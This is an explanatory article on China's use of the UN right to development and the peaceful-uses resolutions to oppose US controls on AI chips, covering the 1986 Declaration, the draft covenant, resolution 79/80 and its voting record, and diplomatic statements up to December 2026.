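# China's right-to-development argument against US controls on AI chips

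## Chip controls and the right to development

Chinese diplomats invoke the right to development, at the United Nations and elsewhere, to oppose US restrictions on the sale of advanced artificial-intelligence (AI) chips. They argue that development is a human right and that AI has become a means of development, so a state that withholds the chips AI depends on denies other countries something they have as much right to as rich countries do. The argument applies a UN declaration adopted in December 1986 to US trade rules that began in 2022.

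### Compute and the US controls

An AI model is stored as a very large table of numbers. To train one, a computer runs examples through the table, measures the error, adjusts the numbers slightly and repeats this many times. To answer a user, it runs the user's words through the finished table. Both tasks consist mostly of multiplications and additions that can be done at the same time, and an AI chip is a processor that does thousands of them at once. Most AI chips developed from graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first built for video games. The processing power these chips supply is called "compute". Developers of the largest models buy or rent it in data centres that link tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

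Few firms can make the best chips, because each stage of production has narrowed to a handful of suppliers. The American company Nvidia designs most of them. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all the leading designs, using extreme ultraviolet light machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells to print the circuits. Three firms make almost all of the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Companies throughout the supply chain use American software and tools, which allows the US to control some chips made abroad. Under its "foreign direct product rule", a chip that a foreign factory makes with US technology can need a US licence just as an American one does.

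The controls on China grew in steps, with some retreats. A client alert from a law firm, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes a clear trend towards expansion since October 2022, "albeit in fits and starts". The main dates are these:

- October 2022: the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, began to require licences for sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China.
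- October 2023: BIS tightened the performance limits and so caught chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just under the first ones.
- December 2024: BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need.
- January 2025: the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that sorted countries into tiers. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it.
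- April 2025: Washington required licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market, then let sales resume that summer.
- December 2025: President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers.
- 31 May 2026: BIS confirmed that sellers need a licence to supply any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the subsidiary is. Trump officials disputed whether there had ever been a gap to close, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026).
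- 19 November 2026: an interim final rule, one that takes effect while the public can still comment, extended the controls to rented compute.

Until that last step, a Chinese company that could not legally buy a leading Nvidia processor could still rent time on one, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia* explains. Sellers now need a licence for covered chips going anywhere in the world if they know a data centre will use them to provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of compute. Morrison Foerster give the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a BIS measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes. The H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022, scores just under 16,000, so the threshold equals a little over 750 H100s, a small cluster by the standards of the leading laboratories. Data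 centres that were already serving Chinese companies above that level have 90 days to obtain a licence. The same rule rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule and added licence requirements for several third countries. Direct sales to China still need a licence, and the licences for the H200 remained in place at the start of December.

Washington's main reason for the controls is military. It wants to keep Chinese developers from getting the computing power behind AI systems that could serve China's armed forces as well as its economy. Some advocates of the controls, including the AI company Anthropic, add a safety reason. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a Rhodium Group research note of 2 December 2026, summarises it as the view that the United States can safely slow its own most advanced AI work only if China slows too.

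### The 1986 Declaration

The UN General Assembly adopted the *Declaration on the Right to Development* on 4 December 1986. Article 1 defines the right as an inalienable human right by which "every human person and all peoples" are entitled to take part in, contribute to and enjoy economic, social, cultural and political development, so growth alone does not satisfy the definition. The preamble describes development as a process that aims to constantly improve everyone's well-being through free participation and a fair distribution of the benefits, and Article 2 makes the human person the central subject of development.

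The right to development came out of decolonisation. According to Subedi's *Declaration on the Right to Development*, an introductory note for the UN's legal website, the Senegalese jurist Keba M'baye first proposed it in 1972. Newly independent states took it up because political independence had not brought economic independence, as Mussi (2025) recounts in *The Draft International Covenant on the Right to Development*. During the drafting, governments of the rich North wanted a right of individuals and those of the Global South wanted a collective one. The phrase about persons and peoples was the compromise. The assembly adopted the declaration by 146 votes to 1, with the United States voting against. Denmark, Finland, West Germany, Iceland, Israel, Japan, Sweden and the United Kingdom abstained.

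American policy has wavered since. At the 1992 Rio environment conference, the United States stated on record that it opposed treating development as a right. A year later, in Vienna, it accepted a declaration that recognised the right as universal and inalienable. More recently it has objected to the idea that states could hold such a right. "States do not have human rights, they guarantee them to individual human beings," the US delegate told a General Assembly committee in November 2024 (Global Policy UN Watch, *UNGA Third Committee adopts resolution on Right to Development*, 2024). The delegate added that none of the core UN human rights conventions recognises the right and that states have never agreed on its meaning. If that is correct, Beijing's complaint about lost chips is not a human rights complaint, though it may be a trade or diplomatic one.

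China's argument also requires the Declaration to bind states in their dealings with one another, and the text gives some support for this. Article 3 places on states a duty to cooperate in "ensuring development and eliminating obstacles to development". Article 4 describes international cooperation as essential in providing developing countries with the means to develop. A UN task force on the right to development concluded that states also bear responsibility when their policies affect people outside their jurisdiction, as export controls do. Subedi goes further, arguing that states can bring human rights claims against other states under the Declaration.

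He also says that the Declaration is not legally binding and does not specify which obligations follow from it. Mussi counts the duty to cooperate among its most controversial elements. Rich countries would have to spend a great deal to meet it, and the text does not define effective cooperation. A later study by the UN's Expert Mechanism on the Right to Development also set no minimum level of aid and no enforceable standard. The Declaration assigns the primary responsibility for creating good conditions for development to people's own governments.

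Mihir Kanade, who chaired the group that drafted a treaty on the right to development, told the same UN committee in October 2024 that opponents were disputing law they had already accepted. The two human rights covenants of 1966 both begin with the right of all peoples to freely pursue their economic, social and cultural development, and the UN Charter commits members to cooperate. His argument is a good reply to the view that only individuals can hold such rights, since the United States is a party to the covenant on civil and political rights. It gives less support to a duty to sell chips. A people's freedom to pursue its development rules out interference by others, but Washington and Beijing disagree about whether refusing to supply chips counts as interference.

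### The draft covenant and China's doctrine

A treaty could settle some of this. According to CETIM's *Draft Pact at the UN General Assembly* (2023), the Human Rights Council began drafting one in 2019 on the initiative of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, and with China's backing. Zamir Akram of Pakistan, who chaired the working group, submitted the final text in July 2023 as the *Draft international covenant on the right to development*. He later told a General Assembly committee that a group of Global North countries had dissociated itself from the negotiations. In October 2023 the council voted 29 to 13, with 5 abstentions, to send the draft to the assembly.

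Several articles of Akram's draft would give the Chinese argument a stronger basis than the Declaration does. Article 8 would commit the parties, in fields including trade and investment, not to impair another party's power to set and carry out its own development priorities. Article 10 would prohibit conduct that impairs another state's ability to meet its obligations under the right. As Mussi reads it, the official commentary extends a state's duty not to impair the right beyond its own territory, to wherever its direct and reasonably foreseeable activities can do harm. Article 13 covers cooperation on access to science, technology and innovation, but it protects the seller by leaving the sharing of knowledge to "mutually agreed terms".

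Article 14 of the draft would make economic coercion a violation of the right to development, but it applies only loosely to the chip dispute. The article concerns pressure that forces a state to subordinate its sovereign rights, as when one government cuts off trade until another changes its policy. Denying compute mostly aims to keep a capability out of reach, whatever the other government does. The draft leaves little room for a general plea of national security, because Article 20 permits no limits on the right except those that result from lawful limits on other human rights.

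Enforcement under the draft treaty would be mild, with a body of experts working in a "non-adversarial and non-punitive manner". People could ask the experts to comment where a failure by States to cooperate had harmed their right to development. Mussi notes that the drafters deliberately wrote "States" rather than "States Parties" in this provision so that the experts could also examine the conduct of countries outside the treaty. In principle, the experts could comment on US chip controls even if the United States never joined, but they could not issue an order.

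The General Assembly has had the draft treaty since 2023, but support for the right to development has narrowed. In December 2008 the assembly passed a resolution on the right by 182 votes to 4. In December 2024 it passed *The right to development* (2024) by 132 to 25, with 30 abstentions. The proposed treaty accounts for at least part of the difference. New Zealand, speaking also for Switzerland, told the committee that a binding instrument was the wrong way forward. Chile abstained because it saw neither a broad consensus for a treaty nor clarity about what the right contains.

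In September 2026, states had yet to negotiate the draft covenant. At a meeting for the Declaration's fortieth anniversary, Uganda, on behalf of the Non-Aligned Movement, asked the assembly to negotiate and adopt a binding covenant (Masaba, *At UN, Uganda pushes for binding covenant on right to development*, 2026). India also urged prompt adoption (webindia123, *India affirms commitment to inclusive development, international cooperation, multilateral reform*, 2026). Mussi thinks the draft could advance quickly or go through a long negotiation. Adoption would not settle the chip dispute, because a treaty binds only the states that join it.

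China's official doctrine puts development first among human rights. A government white paper of December 2016 ranked subsistence and development as the primary, basic rights, and that autumn China and Cuba had submitted the draft UN resolution *The right to development* (2016). Sun Lei, China's deputy permanent representative to the UN, restated the doctrine at an event in New York on 30 October 2026. "Without development, there would be no human rights to speak of," he said, according to *UN calls for intl cooperation on right to development* (2026), a report in the state-owned China Daily.

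That sentence is fairly uncontroversial as a claim about causes, since people without food, schools or clinics can make little use of their other rights. But if it ranks development above other rights, it conflicts with the Declaration that China celebrates. Article 6 requires equal attention to civil, political, economic, social and cultural rights, and the preamble adds that promoting some rights cannot justify denying others. In the 2024 debate, the European Union similarly said that states may never use a lack of development as a pretext for neglecting their human rights obligations. The ranking matters for chip controls because, if every other right depends on development, a measure that slows development damages all of them, and a government that invokes national security has far more harm to outweigh.

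The doctrine doesn't mention chips, however, and Chinese diplomats do not always apply it to them. At the September anniversary meeting, Sun said that all countries have an equal right to pursue economic and social development, opposed unilateral sanctions and additional tariffs, and called for progress on the treaty. In the state news agency Xinhua's report, *UN calls for renewed efforts to realize right to development* (Zhang, 2026), he mentions AI only as an emerging challenge, alongside climate change and public health.

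### Three claims in one argument

When Chinese statements mention chips, they often conflate three claims: that the controls violate China's own right to development, that every state has an equal right to develop AI, and that the controls harm poorer countries. Each claim needs different evidence, but China counts itself part of the Global South, which makes it easy to move from one to another.

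The charge that the United States is violating China's own right to development has the most conditions to meet. The right belongs to persons and peoples, so the controls must harm the Chinese people, not only their government's plans. The United States must owe the Chinese people a duty, which it denies and which no treaty in force between the two countries spells out. The controls must set back development as the Declaration defines it, meaning well-being, participation and a fair share of the benefits. Any security reason for the controls must also be too weak to justify them.

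There is decent evidence that the controls do some harm to Chinese AI companies. Rhodium Group estimates that robust enforcement and an end to the H200 licences would double the ratio of US compute to compute available to Chinese firms in 2027, from 6:1 to 12:1. The ratio in 2030 would depend mainly on China's own chip factories, and could widen to 17:1 if they struggle or fall to 5:1 if they do well. AFP reported in *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had been drawing closer to their US rivals. It cited experts who expect the tighter rules to reduce the laboratories' access to chips in the short term while giving Beijing more reason to develop its own.

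All of this evidence concerns how AI laboratories compare with their competitors. It does not measure incomes, health or schooling, which can keep improving even if a country falls behind at the frontier of AI. Some of the shortage also comes from Beijing's own choice to turn down chips it could buy. Rhodium Group describes the government as trying to forgo US chips in order to become self-reliant.

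The claim of an equal right to develop AI rests on principle and does not depend on any injury to China. The closest statement of that principle in the Declaration is a line in the preamble that treats an equal chance to develop as due to nations as well as to their people. Applying that line to AI chips takes two further steps. Equality of opportunity in general has to extend to one particular technology, and the right to develop that technology has to include a claim on what other countries make. The second step is much harder, because a right to build AI might require other countries to sell, or it might mean only that nobody may stop a state from building AI with what it has or can persuade others to sell.

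On the narrower reading, refusing to export finished chips does not violate the right to development. The restrictions on chipmaking equipment, and on foreign factories that produce Chinese-designed chips, are harder to justify because they hinder China's efforts to make its own chips. A right that every state holds equally would also belong to states under a Security Council arms embargo. Few governments would accept that without a security exception, and the dispute would then be over who decides when the exception applies.

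The claim that the controls harm poorer countries is a factual one, and it could be true even if nobody's rights were at stake. For it to be true, the controls would have to leave those countries with fewer chips, less rented compute or worse AI models than they would otherwise have. This could happen directly, where US rules restrict sales to them, or indirectly, if Chinese suppliers would have served them more cheaply without the controls. A lack of chips would also have to be what holds these countries back, because an export licence will do little for a country that lacks electricity, trained engineers or money.

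Developing countries' own statements on the right to development only partly support this last condition. In the 2024 debate, Pakistan and Egypt focused on debt and access to finance. At the October 2026 event, Claudia Fuentes Julio, a UN human rights official, said that 3.7 billion people live in countries that spend more on servicing external debt than on health or education. AI has begun to come up alongside these older concerns. allAfrica's *Right to Development* (2026), a UN News report on the September meeting, lists "levelling the AI playing field" among the challenges ahead, and Secretary-General António Guterres warned at that meeting that AI could drive exclusion. Neither remark attributes the inequality to US export controls.

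Resolving one of these complaints may not resolve the others. If the United States exempted every buyer in Africa, Latin America and South-East Asia, China's grievance would remain. If it let Nvidia sell freely to China, that grievance would largely disappear, but a country that cannot afford the chips would be no closer to having them.

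## The UN resolutions on peaceful uses of technology, 2021 to 2026

The 1986 Declaration has no article on trade in technology, so Chinese diplomats have turned to arms-control law for a rule on the subject. Since 2021 China has submitted a resolution called "Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security" to the UN General Assembly four times, and the Assembly has adopted every version. "Peaceful uses" means the civilian uses of technology that also has military uses. In the resolution, the Assembly recognises that all states have a right to take part in the exchange of such technology and expresses concern about restrictions on its export.

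The UN General Assembly adopted the first resolution in the series, 76/234, on 24 December 2021, more than nine months before BIS began to restrict AI chips. It adopted the second, 77/96, on 7 December 2022, two months after those restrictions began. It adopted the third, resolution 79/80, *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2024), on 2 December 2024, and a fourth in December 2026. Resolution 79/80 does not mention AI, semiconductors or computing, so Chinese officials who apply it to chips are interpreting a text about technology in general.

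Each version of the resolution goes first to the First Committee, where UN members discuss disarmament and international security, and then to the full Assembly. The 2021 draft asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views in a report. According to a UN meeting summary from that December, the Assembly postponed its vote until the budget committee had reported on the draft's expected cost.

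### The right in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear material. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, provided they keep the promise about weapons. A separate clause gives the parties a right to participate in the "fullest possible exchange" of nuclear equipment, materials and information. The treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons contain similar clauses on exchange, though neither calls the right inalienable.

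Resolution 79/80 merges the two parts of Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty into an "inalienable right of all States" to join in the "fullest possible exchange" of goods and knowledge for peaceful purposes. The wording is close to the treaty's, but the resolution extends the right from nuclear energy to any technology with a peaceful purpose, and from the treaty's parties to all states, including India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined. In the treaty, "inalienable" describes what a state does for itself, such as running reactors, but the resolution applies the word to exchange with other countries, which requires a willing supplier.

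That last change matters for chips because, by applying the word "inalienable" to exchange, the drafters moved towards the wider meaning of a right to develop AI, which includes a claim on what other countries make. But a right to take part in exchange does not entitle a country to any particular item. Nuclear suppliers have refused for decades to sell uranium enrichment equipment to most countries, and maintain that they still honour Article IV.

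All the weapons treaties combine a ban on a weapon with a promise to leave civilian science and trade alone. This can reasonably be read as reflecting a broader principle that a government controlling exports for security reasons should go no further than the danger requires. If that principle is sound for uranium and nerve-gas ingredients, it seems sound for processors too.

The right to peaceful nuclear technology under the Non-Proliferation Treaty comes with obligations, but the resolution attaches no equivalent ones to other technologies. No state has renounced any military use of AI in exchange for chips, and no agency inspects data centres as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects reactors. Sellers of nuclear fuel can rely on inspectors to count it after delivery, but sellers of AI chips have no such assurance, even though the same processor can serve both a hospital and an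 air force. The analogy with the treaty would therefore support access to chips for countries that accept verified limits on how they use them, but China is asking for much more than that.

### Resolution 79/80 clause by clause

Resolution 79/80 gives the Assembly's reasons in a 22-paragraph preamble and its requests in three numbered paragraphs at the end. Nearly everything about rights is in the preamble.

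Few governments would object to the opening. The Assembly recalls the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons treaties, reaffirms that states need to meet their obligations on disarmament and non-proliferation, and describes the spread of such weapons as a threat to peace. It recognises that development and international security reinforce each other. Directly after the inalienable right, the text says that measures against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons "should not hamper" cooperation on peaceful technology, and that states should not abuse the right to peaceful uses in order to spread weapons. This safeguard covers only those weapons, so a government that fears AI will improve another country's conventional forces or cyberattacks has no similar sentence to cite.

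The right to development appears once, in the tenth paragraph, where the Assembly reaffirms "the equal rights of all States in terms of peaceful uses" and recognises that science, technology and innovation offer opportunities "for the full enjoyment of the right to development by all". This wording does not establish that withholding technology violates the right to development. Foreign universities similarly offer opportunities to enjoy the right to education, but they do not violate that right when they reject an applicant from abroad. The paragraph also combines a right of states, to peaceful uses, with the right to development, which the 1986 Declaration gives to persons and peoples. It is unclear whether "by all" refers to states or to persons and peoples.

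The paragraphs after it make an economic case. The Assembly acknowledges that all countries "are entitled to benefit from science and technology" and that "broad and equitable access to goods and technologies" helps them develop. It welcomes member states' promises to narrow the technology gap between developed and developing countries. The practical proposals, however, all belong to the weapons treaties, and none covers electronics. They are more technical cooperation through the International Atomic Energy Agency, a mechanism to carry out the article on exchange in the Biological Weapons Convention, and a plan of action for the matching article in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

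In the eighteenth paragraph, the Assembly expresses concern about "undue and increasing restrictions on exports" of technology for peaceful purposes, particularly to developing countries. It singles out "unilateral coercive measures that violate international law" and efforts to impose such measures through non-proliferation arrangements. In UN usage, unilateral coercive measures are sanctions and similar pressure that a state applies without authority from the Security Council.

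Whether US chip controls fall under this paragraph depends on several undefined terms. The chips would have to count as technology for peaceful purposes, though armed forces also use them. The restrictions would have to be "undue", a term for which the Assembly gives no test. The text could also mean either that all unilateral coercive measures violate international law or that the Assembly is concerned only with those that do. The United States can accept the narrower reading and deny that its controls are illegal. It can also argue that they are not coercive in the ordinary sense, since they are not conditional on a change in Chinese policy.

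In two further paragraphs, the Assembly considers that multilateral, universal and non-discriminatory agreements are the best way to address proliferation, and that existing control arrangements should be "transparent and inclusive" and should place no undue restrictions on what developing countries need for sustainable development. These arrangements are informal groups of exporting states that agree on lists of sensitive goods. The Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear items, the Australia Group covers chemical and biological items, the Missile Technology Control Regime covers missiles, and the Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, including electronics. Of the four, China belongs only to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so the call for inclusiveness is partly a request for a say in rules that other states wrote.

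The numbered paragraphs ask for much less than the preamble might lead one to expect:

1. The Assembly urges states to take concrete measures to promote cooperation on peaceful technology and "not to maintain any restrictions incompatible with the obligations undertaken", without prejudice to their duties on non-proliferation.
2. It encourages states to continue their dialogue, identify gaps and explore ways forward, "such as formulating guiding principles as appropriate".
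3. It puts the subject on the provisional agenda for its session of 2026.

The phrase about incompatible restrictions comes from Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention, where it refers to obligations under that convention. The resolution does not tie the phrase to any treaty, so a state breaches this paragraph only if some other agreement already prohibits the restriction. No arms-control treaty obliges anyone to sell processors. Trade law is a more promising basis for a claim, because the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade prohibits most export restrictions. But the agreement also has an exception for measures that a member considers necessary to protect its essential security interests, including measures on goods meant for armed forces.

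The resolution cannot create an obligation by itself, because the Assembly can only make recommendations to states on matters like this. A series of resolutions may help to show that states accept a principle as law. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, however, the International Court of Justice found that several Assembly resolutions fell short of this because so many states had voted against them or abstained. The peaceful-uses resolutions have the same weakness, and the countries that vote against them include most of those that make advanced chips and the equipment to make them.

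### Objections from exporting countries

In June 2022 the UN Secretary-General published the report that the Assembly had requested in 2021, *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2022). It collects replies from 32 governments and the European Union. China, Russia, Pakistan, Egypt and Cuba replied, as did the United States, Britain and Japan. The collection has no replies from Brazil, India, Indonesia, Nigeria or South Africa, which suggests that some of the largest developing countries did not treat the subject as urgent in the spring of 2022.

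Australia, which has chaired the Australia Group since it began, wrote one of the more detailed objections to the resolution. It voted against the resolution in 2021, both in committee and in the full Assembly. It agreed with most of the principles in the preamble, including the importance of science for development, but rejected the premise that export control regimes discriminate against developing countries. Australia argued that the regimes make trade in sensitive goods possible by giving sellers confidence that buyers will not misuse the goods. It found "no evidence" that any country had ever been denied an export for peaceful purposes because the seller belonged to one of these regimes.

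That last claim is strong partly because of how Australia framed it. Members of the Australia Group share information and agree on common lists, but each government makes its own licensing decisions and none can veto another's. Nearly any refusal therefore counts as a national act rather than a result of the collaboration. This distinction probably makes little difference to a factory in a developing country that cannot get a chemical reactor.

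The Australia Group's history shows why exporters want to coordinate their controls. In August 1984, after allegations of chemical weapons use in the Iran-Iraq war, Australia placed export controls on eight chemicals that Iraq was known to be seeking for such weapons. Fourteen other countries adopted similar controls. Buyers evaded them by using front companies and exploiting differences between the countries' lists, so the 15 governments met in June 1985 to align their rules. The United States faces a comparable problem with AI chips, which Chinese companies have been able to access through foreign subsidiaries and rented data centres.

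Australia also expected the resolution to reduce trade. Members of the regimes exchange sensitive information about suspected weapons programmes, and they would share less if they had to open their meetings to all states, including those seeking such weapons. Licensing officers would then know less about each buyer and would refuse more applications to be safe. This argument is plausible, but it applies to demands for full participation, and resolution 79/80 asks only for arrangements to be transparent and inclusive "in line with their respective mandates".

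Australia argued that the resolution risked eroding every state's right to protect its security by regulating its exports, alone or with others. It also thought that development belonged in the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, and that raising it among disarmament diplomats would only cause friction. Moving the debate there would suit exporting countries, because it would separate the demand for technology from the security rules that China wants to discuss. Australia suggested that the United Nations instead help countries set up effective export controls of their own.

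Much of this defence does not apply to AI chips. Australia assured critics that members of its group refuse a sale only when they see an unacceptable risk that the goods will end up in a suspected programme for weapons of mass destruction. The United States could not give the same assurance about processors, because its licence requirements depend on performance, ownership and quantities of compute, and they apply to companies that nobody suspects of making weapons. The sovereignty objection applies much better. The chip controls are mainly an American decision under American law, and the argument that a state may decide what leaves its territory does not depend on the kind of weapon it fears.

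### The working paper of October 2024

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs set out the country's answers in its *Working Paper on UNGA Resolution “Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses”* (2024), published that October while the third version was before the First Committee. The paper lists the changes since 2022 and the documents they came from. Several of the changes come from declarations that developing countries had recently agreed among themselves.

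The ministry cites the outcome of the September 2023 summit of the Group of 77 and China, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries at the UN, for the sentence on the right to development. It cites the same document and the outcome of the Non-Aligned Movement's nineteenth summit, held in January 2024, for the passage on "undue and increasing restrictions" and unilateral coercive measures. The movement has also long held that proliferation concerns call for universal and non-discriminatory agreements. The ministry draws on the Pact for the Future, which UN members concluded in September 2024, for the promise to help developing countries use science peacefully.

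Borrowing summit language is sensible diplomacy, because a government that has endorsed a sentence at a summit will find it awkward to vote against it at the UN. It also lets China present its draft as the common position of the Global South, though the evidence for that is weaker than the borrowed language suggests. The Group of 77 has 134 members, but only 105 states voted for resolution 79/80, so at least 29 members did not vote for a text based partly on their own declaration.

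The ministry also goes further than the resolution. It writes that the right to peaceful use is not "a byproduct of fulfilling the non-proliferation obligations", and calls it an inevitable requirement for states to realise their right to development. This responds to the objection that Article IV is one half of a bargain. Peaceful use would extend no further than the treaties if it were only a reward for giving up weapons, whereas a right that follows from the right to development exists without a treaty and covers every technology needed for development.

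The argument is consistent, but it relies on a version of the right to development that the 1986 Declaration does not contain. The ministry speaks of "the right to development of all States", the kind of state-held right the United States objects to. China could avoid the problem by arguing that a state imports technology on behalf of its people. It would then have to show that the people benefit, which is harder than showing that a company or a ministry wanted the goods.

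In the passage most important to the chip dispute, the ministry concedes that all countries have the right to protect their national security and that states therefore "have the sovereignty to control dual use equipment, materials and technologies as necessary". It adds that the resolution has never denied the legitimacy of such controls, and that necessary controls help to create a stable environment for development. The concession answers Australia's complaint about sovereignty almost completely. China would find it hard to say anything else, because it has export controls of its own.

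Advanced AI chips are dual-use goods by almost any definition, so China's concession implies that the United States may control them as far as necessary. The two sides still disagree about how far that is and who should judge it. In response, the ministry encourages the control regimes to explain to other countries the "necessity and rationality" of tightening controls on particular items, and to consider their suggestions. It also describes participation in the governance of export controls as another inalienable right of all states, although the Non-Proliferation Treaty contains no such right. Under this scheme, Washington would still make the final decision but would have to defend it to the countries it affects.

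The ministry also cites the exporters' own commitments against them. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group have declared that they should not unjustly hinder nuclear trade. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement have undertaken not to aim it at any particular country or bloc and not to obstruct genuine civilian trade. The ministry contrasts these commitments with the conduct of "a certain country", evidently the United States, which it says has openly spoken of rebuilding CoCom, the Cold War committee through which Western governments coordinated their embargo on the Soviet bloc until 1994.

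The comparison with Wassenaar is probably the paper's best argument on chips, since BIS openly wrote its rules with China in mind. But Wassenaar's undertaking not to target any country binds the arrangement as a group. Its members agreed from the start that each would make its own export decisions, and the United States did not impose the chip controls through Wassenaar. A member can therefore target a single country without breaking the arrangement's terms, even if this is hard to reconcile with its spirit.

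The ministry also responds to two statistics that it attributes to the same unnamed country, which says that export controls apply to less than one per cent of world trade and that licensing officers reject only a single-digit percentage of applications. If rejected applications are of average value, these figures would put refusals below a thousandth of world trade. The ministry replies that the one per cent consists of the most advanced equipment and technology, which poorer countries need to catch up. This is a fair point, because the value of a shipment is a poor guide to its importance. A small number of processors can determine whether a laboratory can train a large model.

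The ministry's reply on refusals is less convincing. It says that most of the rejected applications come from developing countries and that the refusals will keep those countries at the low end of the international division of labour, but it gives no figures. China also counts itself as a developing country, so the statement about applications could be true even if nearly all the rejected sales were to Chinese buyers and hardly any were to Africa or Latin America. The ministry overlooks a better answer. A low refusal rate is weak evidence that a control has little effect, because companies that expect to be turned down usually do not apply, and the statistics do not count the sales they never attempted.

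The ministry cites "many specific examples" in the Secretary-General's report as evidence that undue restrictions have long existed. The same report includes Australia's denial that the regimes cause any such restrictions. The Secretary-General's staff compiled the replies without judging between them, so neither side can cite the report as a UN finding.

The working paper does not mention AI or chips. The closest it comes is electronics, which the ministry lists with nuclear technology, biology, chemistry, communications, aerospace and aviation as a field in which countries need access to goods to meet the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

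### How the votes have moved

Support for the resolution grew with each version up to 2024. The last column of the table shows how many of the Assembly's 193 members cast no vote at all.

| Resolution | Date | For | Against | Abstaining | Not voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76/234 | 24 December 2021 | 78 | 53 | 32 | 30 |
| 77/96 | 7 December 2022 | 94 | 53 | 28 | 18 |
| 79/80 | 2 December 2024 | 105 | 53 | 24 | 11 |

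Between 2021 and 2024, China gained 27 votes, while abstentions fell by 8, absences fell by 19, and opposition stayed at 53. In net terms, China won over governments that had abstained or been absent, but made no progress against the United States and its allies. The arguments in the working paper do not seem to have reduced the opposition, even though the concession on dual-use controls addressed one of Australia's main objections.

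The resolution passed comfortably in 2024, with almost exactly two votes in favour for every vote against. But those 105 votes came from only 54 per cent of the UN's members, most of which are developing countries. The rise in support after 2021 is not clear evidence of a reaction to chip controls, because the text changed between votes and the number of absent states fell most in 2022, when the AI chip rules were only two months old and applied mainly to China.

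A better comparison is with the resolution on the right to development that the Assembly passed in the same month as 79/80. The peaceful-uses text received 27 fewer votes in favour and 28 more against. The two resolutions differ in other ways, and the one on the right to development was itself controversial because of a dispute over a treaty. Still, many governments endorse the right, or at least don't oppose it, but withhold support when China connects it to export controls.

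### The 2026 version and the "technology iron curtain"

Chinese diplomats were slow to bring AI into this part of their argument. In a statement that the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in October 2025, a Chinese delegate called for a prudent and responsible approach to military applications of AI, and then said that non-proliferation should not undermine the right of all countries to use science and technology peacefully. The first point makes this right difficult to apply to AI, because if military applications need caution, a seller of AI chips has some reason to be cautious about where the chips go.

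The fourth version came before the First Committee in the autumn of 2026. At the United Nations on 8 October, Sun Xiaobo, China's senior arms-control official, called for more cooperation on the peaceful use of technology, according to China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026). The committee adopted the Chinese draft by vote on 31 October, Beijing time.

Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning summarised the draft two days later, as reported in *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026) by Yicai, a Chinese financial news outlet. She said the draft calls for balancing development with security, strengthening the UN's role and protecting developing countries' lawful right to use technology peacefully. It also urges states to promote cooperation and avoid restrictions that conflict with their international obligations. She described carrying out the resolution as a priority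 of the Global Security Initiative, a set of international security principles that President Xi Jinping announced in 2022.

Every element of Mao's summary has a counterpart in resolution 79/80 of 2024. The request about restrictions dates back to the first paragraph of the 2021 version, and it still depends on obligations that states have accepted elsewhere. Her summary differs mainly in emphasis. She spoke of the rights of developing countries, whereas the 2024 text recognises a right of all states and asks for particular attention to developing ones. Nothing in her summary suggests that the new version contains a rule on AI or computing.

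The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 4 December 2026, Beijing time. At that day's press conference, Guo Jiakun, another Foreign Ministry spokesperson, linked it to AI, according to the Xinhua report *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向* (Wan and Cao, 2026). He said that AI and other new technologies were developing rapidly while the gaps between North and South in technology and development kept widening. He also said that the resolution reflected developing countries' legitimate demand to use technology peacefully and set out specific requirements for removing undue restrictions.

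Guo added that the resolution had again passed with a high vote, but gave no count. He said this showed that abusing export controls, piling up restrictions against other countries and building a "technology iron curtain" had no popular support. He did not name the United States or mention chips, but he spoke 15 days after Washington extended its controls to rented compute, and most listeners probably understood the reference.

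Guo's remarks attribute more to the resolution than the 2024 wording supports. In resolution 79/80 the Assembly expresses concern about undue restrictions and asks states to drop those that break existing obligations, but it does not identify any restriction of either kind. Guo mentioned AI when describing the circumstances in which states voted, but he did not say that the text refers to it. A government could vote for the resolution because it has had trouble importing laboratory equipment or satellite parts, without having any opinion about Nvidia's sales to China.

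## The Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023

The peaceful-uses resolutions cover technology in general. China made a similar claim specifically about AI in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping announced on 18 October 2023. He was speaking in Beijing at the third Belt and Road Forum, a summit for governments in China's overseas infrastructure programme, according to *Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023). China Daily reported that in the same speech he opposed "unilateral sanctions, economic coercion and decoupling and supply chain disruption".

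A day before China announced the initiative, BIS issued its October 2023 chip rules, which covered Nvidia's A800 and H800, as International Business Times noted. Governments rarely draft such a document in a day, so if the initiative was a response to American controls, it was probably a response to those of October 2022.

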